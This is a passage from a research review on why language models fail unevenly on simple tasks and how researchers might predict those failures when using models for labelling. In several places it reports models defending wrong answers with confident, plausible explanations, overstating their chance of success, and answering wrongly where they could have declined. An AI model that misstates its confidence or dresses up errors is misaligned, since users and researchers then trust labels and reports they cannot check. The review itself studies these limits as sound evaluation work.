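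A year later McCoy's group tested o1-preview, and the effect was smaller but still there. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It did much better on some rare tasks that earlier models had failed, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), changed the rules of eleven tasks. In one, the models had to add in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over, so one writes 2 and carries 1. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9. Other tasks involved a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 and a chess board with the knights and bishops swapped. Each task came with a simpler question that checked whether the model had understood the new rule,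 so a misread instruction can't explain all of the errors. The models usually did better than chance under the new rules, so they had some general skill, but less than their scores on the familiar versions suggested.

The chess study with GPT-5 shows that much stronger models still struggle with unfamiliar versions of a task. Tests of whether a model can follow what other people believe show a similar pattern. In a typical test, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model has to say where the owner will look for it. Song and colleagues write that GPT-3 largely failed such tests and that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard ones, but that simple changes still disrupted the newer models' answers.

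Researchers who use models for labelling often change the rules of a familiar task without realizing it. A codebook may define "protest" to include petitions, or tell coders to ignore sarcasm when they judge tone. A model that labels protests well under the everyday definition may still apply that definition to some texts. A test on published data that uses the everyday definition wouldn't reveal these errors.

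### Alice's brothers and Tom Cruise's mother

In 2024, most leading models failed a short puzzle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. In Nezhurina and colleagues' *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), even models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had low average accuracy, and their success varied sharply between versions of the puzzle with the same structure and difficulty. The models expressed strong confidence in wrong answers and gave plausible explanations for them, so a researcher could not have identified the errors from the explanations. Like the "strawberry" question, the puzzle is now too well known to be a good test.

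In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could recall facts in reverse. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but named the famous child from the parent's name only 33% of the time. The parents are much less famous than their children, which could account for some of the gap, so Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts, such as that a fictional person composed a fictional piece of music. GPT-3 could often complete these facts when prompted in the order used in training. In the reverse order it almost never could, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

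This failure affects what a model can recall from its training. When "A is B" is in the prompt, models can usually work out that B is A, so the failure is unlikely to affect a researcher who supplies the documents. But a researcher who asks a model to list from memory the companies a person has directed could get an incomplete list, even if the model names the right director when asked about each company. Web search can avoid the problem when the facts are online.

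### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Many researchers ask a model to define a concept before they use the model for labelling. If it defines populism well, they feel safer letting it label speeches as populist. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones.

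In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said the word didn't rhyme. A person who can explain the scheme that well would rarely do this.

The failure rates were 55% for classifying examples and 40% for both producing and editing them, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the classification rate to make guessing equal 100%. A rate of 55% therefore means that about 28% of the classifications were wrong, which would still ruin most studies. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better, but a good definition remains weak evidence that a model will label texts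 correctly. Testing the model on a few dozen texts is a better check and takes little longer.

### Bad questions and *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sometimes a model fails because the question is faulty. Joshua Vendrow and colleagues reviewed GSM8K's test questions in 2025 and removed or corrected more than a hundred that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 3.1 405B had each made 45 errors on the old version, but Claude made 2 on the cleaned version and Llama made 17. The faulty questions had made Claude look unreliable when it was very reliable, and hidden a large difference between the two models.

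The best-known dispute over faulty questions began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

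Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days with a short paper that listed Claude Opus as its first author. He pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Lawsen also objected to making models write out every move. A tower of n disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, that is about 328,000 tokens, far above the experiment's limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves, models could write one.

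Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Its point about the river crossing was right, but the length limit can't explain most of the Tower of Hanoi results. Ten disks need only 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at around that size. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable river crossings, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They still began to struggle with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages.

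One of the two famous failures was therefore the testers' error, and the other was at least partly real. A program would be a good answer for most practical purposes. But a model that can write a correct procedure may still be unable to follow it by hand through hundreds of steps, and a researcher who asks a model to apply a long codebook without tools relies on its ability to follow the steps.

Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a reader might reasonably assume that the clauses about small kiwis are there for a reason. This may be a fair defence of wrong answers to some questions, but it is a poor one for the kiwi question, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. It also doesn't explain why examples with irrelevant details failed to help. Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked for broken questions by inspecting ten versions of every template and reviewing any question that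 fewer than two models had solved. For Humanity's First Exam, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly.

### People slip too

People also make mistakes when a question changes. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an age from the numbers. According to the review of word problems, 15-year-olds solved on average 41% of the selected items from PISA, an international school test, while o3 solved them all. The review also concludes that the models probably outperform students even on problems that need real-world knowledge, though both make the same errors. Song and colleagues describe other biases that models share with people, such as giving too much weight to the first number they see or answering differently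 when the same question is presented in another form.

In Humanity's First Exam, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, well below the best models. The raters were not tested for 16 correct answers in a row, so nobody knows whether people would beat Astra's 92.4% on that measure. Most of the earlier experiments also lack a human comparison on the same pairs of questions, so they show that the models were inconsistent, but not that they were more inconsistent than an inattentive person would be.

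The models' errors still matter, even though people make mistakes too. A researcher usually has some idea of what confuses people, and can shorten the shifts or rewrite the instructions. It is harder to guess which questions will confuse a model, and human ratings of difficulty may be a poor guide. Five human coders will also misread different texts, so the researcher can look for errors where they disagree. A single model often labels the entire collection and can repeat the same misreading throughout.

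## Proposed explanations for the uneven performance

A researcher who knew why models fail on some easy questions could guess which texts in a collection a model might mislabel. Researchers have proposed several causes: the statistics of the training text, the skills developers train for, shortcuts that replace knowledge of a subject, errors that build up over many steps, and randomness. A failure can have more than one of these causes, and many probably do.

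### Likely and unlikely answers

A network that learned by predicting the next word may favour probable text even when a task has only one right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this prediction from the training objective and then tested it. Bayes' rule shows how it could work. For an input x, such as a coded message, and a possible answer y,

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y).

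P(y) is how common the answer is as a piece of text, and P(x | y) is how well it fits the input. Only one decoding fits a coded message, so P(y) shouldn't matter. But if the network applies the code imperfectly, wrong decodings still get some probability. Suppose the network's P(x | y) is 20 times as high for the right answer as for a wrong one, but the wrong answer is 100 times as common. The wrong answer is then 5 times as probable. If a better network's P(x | y) is 1,000 times as high for the right answer, the right answer is 10 times as probable. This may be why the effect was smaller in o1-preview than in GPT-4 but didn't disappear.

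McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It translated sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare version with 23%. When given a coded message with each letter shifted by 12 places, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Someone who saw only that answer would have no reason to doubt it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the same effect appears in a range of models and tasks.

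The team deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make errors, so these gaps are probably larger than in ordinary use. They also left out the training that follows next-word prediction, reasoning that it is much shorter. Developers have greatly expanded that later training since 2023, so the assumption is weaker now.

The form of the input also affects performance. Software cuts "strawberry" into tokens, for example "str", "aw" and "berry", and gives the network a number for each one. The network never receives the letters, so it has to learn from other text how tokens are spelled. This explains why models that wrote good essays miscounted the r's, and why spelling the word out first helps.

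Text statistics may also explain the car wash answers, since most advice about a 50-metre trip is to walk. They don't explain GPT-4o's failed ABAB poem. In a rhyming poem, a word that rhymes is usually more likely to come next, so favouring probable text should have helped.

### What developers train for

In late 2025 Karpathy argued that models are uneven because their abilities peak in areas where a computer can check the answers. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests millions of times, which gives developers an almost unlimited supply of practice problems with reliable scores. They have no comparable way to check whether a model has correctly recognised sarcasm in an interview.

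*Cognitive Dark Matter* argues more broadly that training data contains the results of human thinking but little of the process. People write down their conclusions much more often than they write down how they noticed they were stuck and decided to try something else. Skills that leave few traces in the data should therefore be unreliable, and the paper predicts weaknesses in six areas: monitoring one's own work, adapting to new rules, learning continually, coming up with new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

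The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits Karpathy's version well. To support the broader version, the three researchers examined 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for models released in late 2025. Nearly all tested skills such as planning and logical reasoning. Of the two clear exceptions, one required models to work out unfamiliar rules and the other required them to help customers. So developers measure some skills much more than others, but this can't show that models are worse at the neglected skills, because that would require scores on those skills.

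The paper, dated August 2026, also cites the ARC-AGI puzzles as a task where people adapt quickly and models struggle. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 only eight months after the test came out. This result fits the idea that a skill improves once developers have a score to improve, and it weakens the paper's case that models need new kinds of training data, such as recordings of brain activity.

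A shortage of relevant training data would explain the chess app with illegal positions, because the web contains plenty of code but few records of programmers checking whether their approach is working. Letter counting is harder to explain this way. A short program can produce any number of letter-counting questions and check the answers, yet leading models got them wrong for years. Perhaps no developer trained on such questions. If so, nobody can apply the theory without knowing what developers trained on, which they usually keep secret.

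OpenAI's records also fit poorly with the simplest version of this explanation. Its agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, although code seems easier to check automatically.

### Shortcuts in place of a map

A network can also predict well by learning rules of thumb that work on its training data, without learning the system that produced it. To test for this, researchers need a system they can describe completely. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the streets of Manhattan. They turned taxi trips into lists of directions, each beginning with an origin and a destination, and trained networks from scratch to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random wandering.

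Almost all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the first network found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect map would allow the same onward routes from both and score 1 on this test, but the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The map the researchers drew from the third network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A correct map with random mistakes added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

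The researchers also forced the networks to take detours. When they replaced 1% of the first network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that the third network contained an accurate map. Each intersection had its own pattern of internal activity, and for 99.6% of intersections the researchers could tell from the pattern at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. When they replaced the current intersection's pattern with that of another intersection one move from the destination, the network chose the right move for the new location in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection's pattern.

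The network failed because it lost track of the taxi's location. Thousands of patterns, each representing an intersection, share a small space and overlap. When the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, the signal for its location weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but illegal at the taxi's real location. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% in the test. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

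| Training routes | Same onward routes (perfect = 1) | Intersections readable inside the network | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 17.1% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99.6% | 100% |

The original diagnosis was therefore probably wrong for the third network, but it still looks plausible for the other two. In December 2025, before the reply, Ludwig and colleagues wrote that there was mixed evidence at best that language models learn how the world works. They based this partly on the taxi study, which two of them had co-written.

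In a later experiment, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), were nonsense.

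The test may have been too hard. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions alone may not have contained enough information to work out the force. But three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the network could have computed directly from the positions.

The clearest example comes from *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026). Bhatia trained a network on solutions to a million random boards of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The network solved 99.9% of new random boards. But when given a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. The network gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

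Only about one random board in three million can be solved within 20 moves, so the million starting boards in the training data probably included none. Yet every solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the network was trained on the easiest boards a million times, but probably only as the last steps of a longer solution. A person who could finish the puzzle from such a board could also solve it as a starting board.

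These networks are tiny compared with commercial models, and each learned only one kind of data. The taxi study also found some evidence in larger models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues fully determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed often differed between the two sets, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

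Shortcuts would explain why GPT-5 proposed more illegal chess moves in unfamiliar positions. They don't explain why a model answers the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, because a fixed shortcut should give the same answer each time.

### Errors that build up

Long tasks give a model more chances to fail. If a model gets each step of an n-step task right with independent probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, so a model with p = 0.999 would solve it only 36% of the time.

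The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, with length defined as the time a person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant risk of failure for each minute of task length. If each step takes a person d minutes, a task of t minutes has t/d steps, and the chance of success is

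S(t) = p^(t/d) = e^(−λt), where λ = −ln p / d.

Let t₈₀ and t₅₀ be the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 80% and 50% of the time. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and 0.5 gives t₈₀ = −ln 0.8 / λ and t₅₀ = −ln 0.5 / λ, so

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32.

The failure rate λ cancels out, so the ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length should be the same for weak and strong agents. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted ratio given the noise in the data. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. *Cognitive Dark Matter* found a ratio of about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos, compared with 0.04 for people.

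A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would imply. The paper describes this with

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. A constant risk means k = 1, recent models have a k of about 0.68, and people have about 0.36. The three researchers suggest that models learned to recover from some of their mistakes in the training that follows next-word prediction.

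The choice of curve matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. Mythos completes half of tasks that take a person 16 hours. If its risk of failure were constant, it should complete 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes. With k = 0.68, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. METR's 2025 study didn't have enough data to measure even 95% reliability with confidence.

A ratio of 0.2 could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but an agent's success rate halves with each extra hour of task length for half the tasks and with each extra 24 hours for the rest. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 41 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks of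 about 3 hours 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.20.

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a similar task twice as long. In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose risk clearly fell during a task. For five leading models in METR's first data release, the risk seemed to rise as a task went on. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. This analysis assumes, among other things, that repeated runs are independent. Settling the question would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

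Accumulating error explains why OpenAI's agents did worse on longer tasks. Checking each step could prevent such failures. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and can catch a mistake and retry once, its chance per step rises to 99.99% and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. A proof of 17 million lines would be hopeless without this kind of checking. But accumulating error can't explain failures on questions that need hardly any steps, such as whether to drive to the car wash.

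### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They split it into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many runs, and variance is how much the runs differ from one another. The study defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so 0 means that the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 means that all its error comes from inconsistency:

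Incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error.

For coding, the researchers scored each software test as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. If the code passes a test with probability q, the average squared error is 1 − q. The squared bias is (1 − q)², and the variance is q(1 − q). With q = 0.7, the total of 0.30 consists of 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so the incoherence is 0.7. For multiple-choice questions they used a version for probabilities,

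E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)],

where CE is the cross-entropy error, y is the right answer, f is the set of probabilities from one run, f̄ is their average (computed on a log scale), and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs for each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance.

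This pattern could arise simply because hard questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the question's median were much less consistent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. However, a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model often writes more because it is going back and forth between answers.

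Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew, but errors on the hardest questions stayed about as consistent or became less so. All these models date from 2025. Some of the measured variance also comes from the prompts, because the researchers changed the worked examples between runs on the multiple-choice tests.

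Someone labelling texts needs different remedies for bias and variance. Averaging over E independent runs divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.06, averaging ten runs lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.046, and further runs cannot bring it below 0.04.

Randomness explains failures that disappear when someone asks again, such as the cases that the model Luna solved in only some passes. It can't explain why GPT-5.2 told users to walk to the car wash ten times out of ten. Splitting error into bias and variance describes the error but doesn't identify its cause. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test the mechanisms that make longer runs less consistent.

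### Do the explanations forecast new failures?

Failures are easy to explain after they happen. The car wash answers could come from common advice about short trips, from limited training in common sense, or from a rule of thumb that links short distances with walking. An explanation is more useful if researchers can use it to predict where a model will fail.

The explanation based on text statistics has the best record of those proposed. McCoy and colleagues made their predictions before running the experiments, and the predicted effect reappeared in later models. Researchers can use this explanation to choose which texts to check by hand, starting with those that would get different labels under the codebook's definition and the everyday one.

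The work on shortcuts has also led to some correct predictions. The taxi networks that did badly on the test of onward routes also did badly on detours. In the planet study's experiments with the board game Othello, networks whose predictions better reflected the state of the board learned new tasks about it more easily. Bhatia could explain the puzzle failure because he had made the training data and knew which boards were missing, but users of commercial models can't explain failures this way.

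A success curve can predict how often an agent will fail on tasks of a given length, but not which of those tasks it will fail. Karpathy's account and *Cognitive Dark Matter* identify broad areas of weakness, which may help someone choose between projects. None of the five explanations can predict which 200 of 10,000 press reports a language model will mislabel. A statistical model trained on past successes and failures might predict individual errors better, even without a theory of their cause.

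Looking inside the models could eventually help explain their failures. In the third taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues traced 93.5% of illegal moves to four kinds of internal failure. But that network had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had a complete map to compare it with.

Large commercial models are much harder to study in this way. In the planet study, Vafa and colleagues warn that the mechanisms inside large models are difficult to understand, and that understanding them might not be enough to predict how a model would behave on new data. Researchers who get their labels from a company's server receive only the model's output, so they can't look inside it.

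## Prediction studies: can failures be foreseen?

A model's users might learn from experience to predict its failures, the model might be able to estimate its own chance of success, or a statistical program might learn to predict failures from a record of the model's past answers. Labelling texts requires instance-level prediction, which means predicting, before the model answers, whether it will label a particular text correctly.

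### How people generalise from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every question. Users see a few answers, form beliefs about what else the model can do, and give it the work they think it can handle. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this with a few symbols. A user's belief that model f will answer question x correctly is b(x | f). After seeing its answer to another question x′, the user has a new belief, b(x | x′, f), and the change is

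Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

The model's performance in use is then

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h is the share of the user's questions that are x, and t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model. But users give different questions to different models, so a model that is better on every benchmark can make a larger share of mistakes in use.

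In their example, one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second can also answer every question about multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, so the first model can answer 100 of the 300 and the second can answer 200. The user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it only those 100 questions, and gets no wrong answers. After watching the second model solve multivariable problems, the user assumes it can do all the mathematics, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 100 wrong answers.

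The second model still gives twice as many right answers, so whether it serves the user worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −c, the first model's total is 100 and the second's is 200 − 100c. The first model, though weaker, is better whenever c is greater than 1. In research, an unnoticed wrong label may well do more harm than a right one does good.

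To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and used those more often. BERT could predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, so people seem to generalise in fairly consistent ways.

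The researchers then used these patterns to compare language models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes had serious consequences, the trend reversed, because people became overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. In those cases, GPT-4 could do worse than weaker models on the questions people would have given it. But respondents saw only one answer before revising each estimate, while regular users see hundreds, and GPT-4 is now more than three years old.

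In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the experiment that gave the "jagged frontier" its name. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case designed to be beyond GPT-4. The consultants had to recommend one of a company's brands for investment, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed how one should read the figures. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had it. Among those with GPT-4, consultants trained to use it did no better than the rest. The researchers didn't ask the consultants to predict whether GPT-4 would fail, so the experiment measures misplaced reliance more than prediction. The drop in accuracy was probably larger than it would be on an average task, because the researchers chose this one to defeat the model.

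People also do poorly when asked directly for a prediction. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes and failures only marginally better than chance.

### Do human difficulty ratings mark out safe questions?

If models failed only at questions people find hard, a researcher could let the model label the easy texts and personally read only the hard ones. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether failures follow human difficulty in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families of models for a 2024 paper in Nature. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the paper from Universitat Politècnica de València, the models were less accurate on tasks that people considered difficult, but they made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including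 on simple tasks. Newer models had improved mainly on the difficult tasks.

The study also found that newer models were much more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline, and that, unlike people, they didn't decline more often as questions got harder. Human checkers often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions, even when they had the option of saying they weren't sure.

These models are now obsolete, though even the best models of late 2026 got some of the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong. Difficulty ratings can still be useful. If a model mislabels 1% of easy texts and 15% of hard ones, checking the hard ones by hand catches most of the errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest are right.

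The time a person needs is another measure of difficulty, and METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, depends on it. METR's standard analysis assumes that each doubling of human time lowers a model's chance of success by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve f to METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models:

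log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β f(log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for more capable models, and β is the same for all of them. The curve is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was therefore hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. Human time separates tasks of a few minutes from tasks of several hours well, but it says little about which of two short tasks a model will fail. Reading and labelling a press report also takes a person minutes. These were software tasks, so the flat stretch may lie elsewhere for reading, but a researcher shouldn't assume that the reports that take longest to code are the ones a model will get wrong.

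### Can models predict their own failures?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve.

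Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a model's estimates of its own success are. The estimates are calibrated if the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% probability of success, and likewise for other values. They discriminate well if the tasks it solves get higher probabilities than the tasks it fails. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

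Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. If it gives every task a probability of 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its estimates are useless for deciding which answers to check. If it gives 95% to the 60 tasks it solves and 90% to the 40 it fails, it is badly overconfident but has an AUROC of 1. A researcher who had graded a few dozen of its answers could set a cut-off between 90% and 95% and catch every failure. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration when a researcher can check a sample.

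Overconfidence does more damage when a model has to decide for itself whether to attempt a task. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. They chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them. If a model accepts a share a of the jobs it can do and a share b of those it can't, its average profit per job offered is

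0.5a − 0.5b.

A model that accepts every job earns nothing, while one that accepts 70% of the feasible jobs and 30% of the others earns 20 cents a job. After failing at some jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of those offered, and its profits rose although it got no better at telling feasible jobs from the others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Even after failing half their jobs, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time.

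In a third experiment, ten models worked through longer software tasks and estimated their chances of success after every step. Only four were significantly better at telling their eventual successes from their failures at the end of the tasks than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

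The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. Overconfidence fell and discrimination improved from one Claude model to the next, but not consistently in the GPT and Llama families. For the Python tasks, the researchers turned off reasoning because a model that reasons can solve the whole task before giving its estimate. A researcher willing to pay for that reasoning may get better estimates.

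Stated confidence seems to capture only part of the information a model has about its own failures. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to rate their confidence and to answer six other self-rating questions, based on a psychological theory of how people evaluate situations. Across 38 tasks, ratings of how much effort a question would take and of the model's ability to answer it usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Ratings related to emotion helped only marginally. A researcher could add the effort and ability questions to a labelling prompt with little extra work and test whether the ratings pick out the errors in a checked sample.

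*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict before the model writes anything whether it will succeed. The probes worked on mathematics and coding problems, but only someone who runs the model can use them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trained a model to predict its own success on each question before answering. This skill carried over to some subjects and datasets that weren't part of the training.

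How well models predict their own performance also depends on what they are asked to predict. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), researchers told the open model gpt-oss-120b to return only its chance of solving a problem, from 0 to 100, without solving it. According to the paper's full title, models can predict the risk of failure but struggle to predict which way of working with other models will be worthwhile. A researcher who knows that a label is doubtful therefore can't tell from that alone whether a second model would improve it.

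### Assessors: learning from past answers

An assessor is a second model, usually a statistical one, that predicts whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly. Assessors that learn directly from the wording of questions often do badly on new kinds of questions, because they pick up words that happened to go with failure in the old ones. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by describing each question in terms of what it requires. They proceeded as follows:

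1. They wrote 18 scales of demand, running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or identifying relevant information, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much time it takes. Each scale comes with descriptions and examples of every level.
2. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people who rated a sample.
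3. They ran 15 language models on all the questions and recorded which answers were right.
4. For each language model, they trained a random forest on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts questions by rules such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3.
5. They tested each assessor on questions that it hadn't seen in training.

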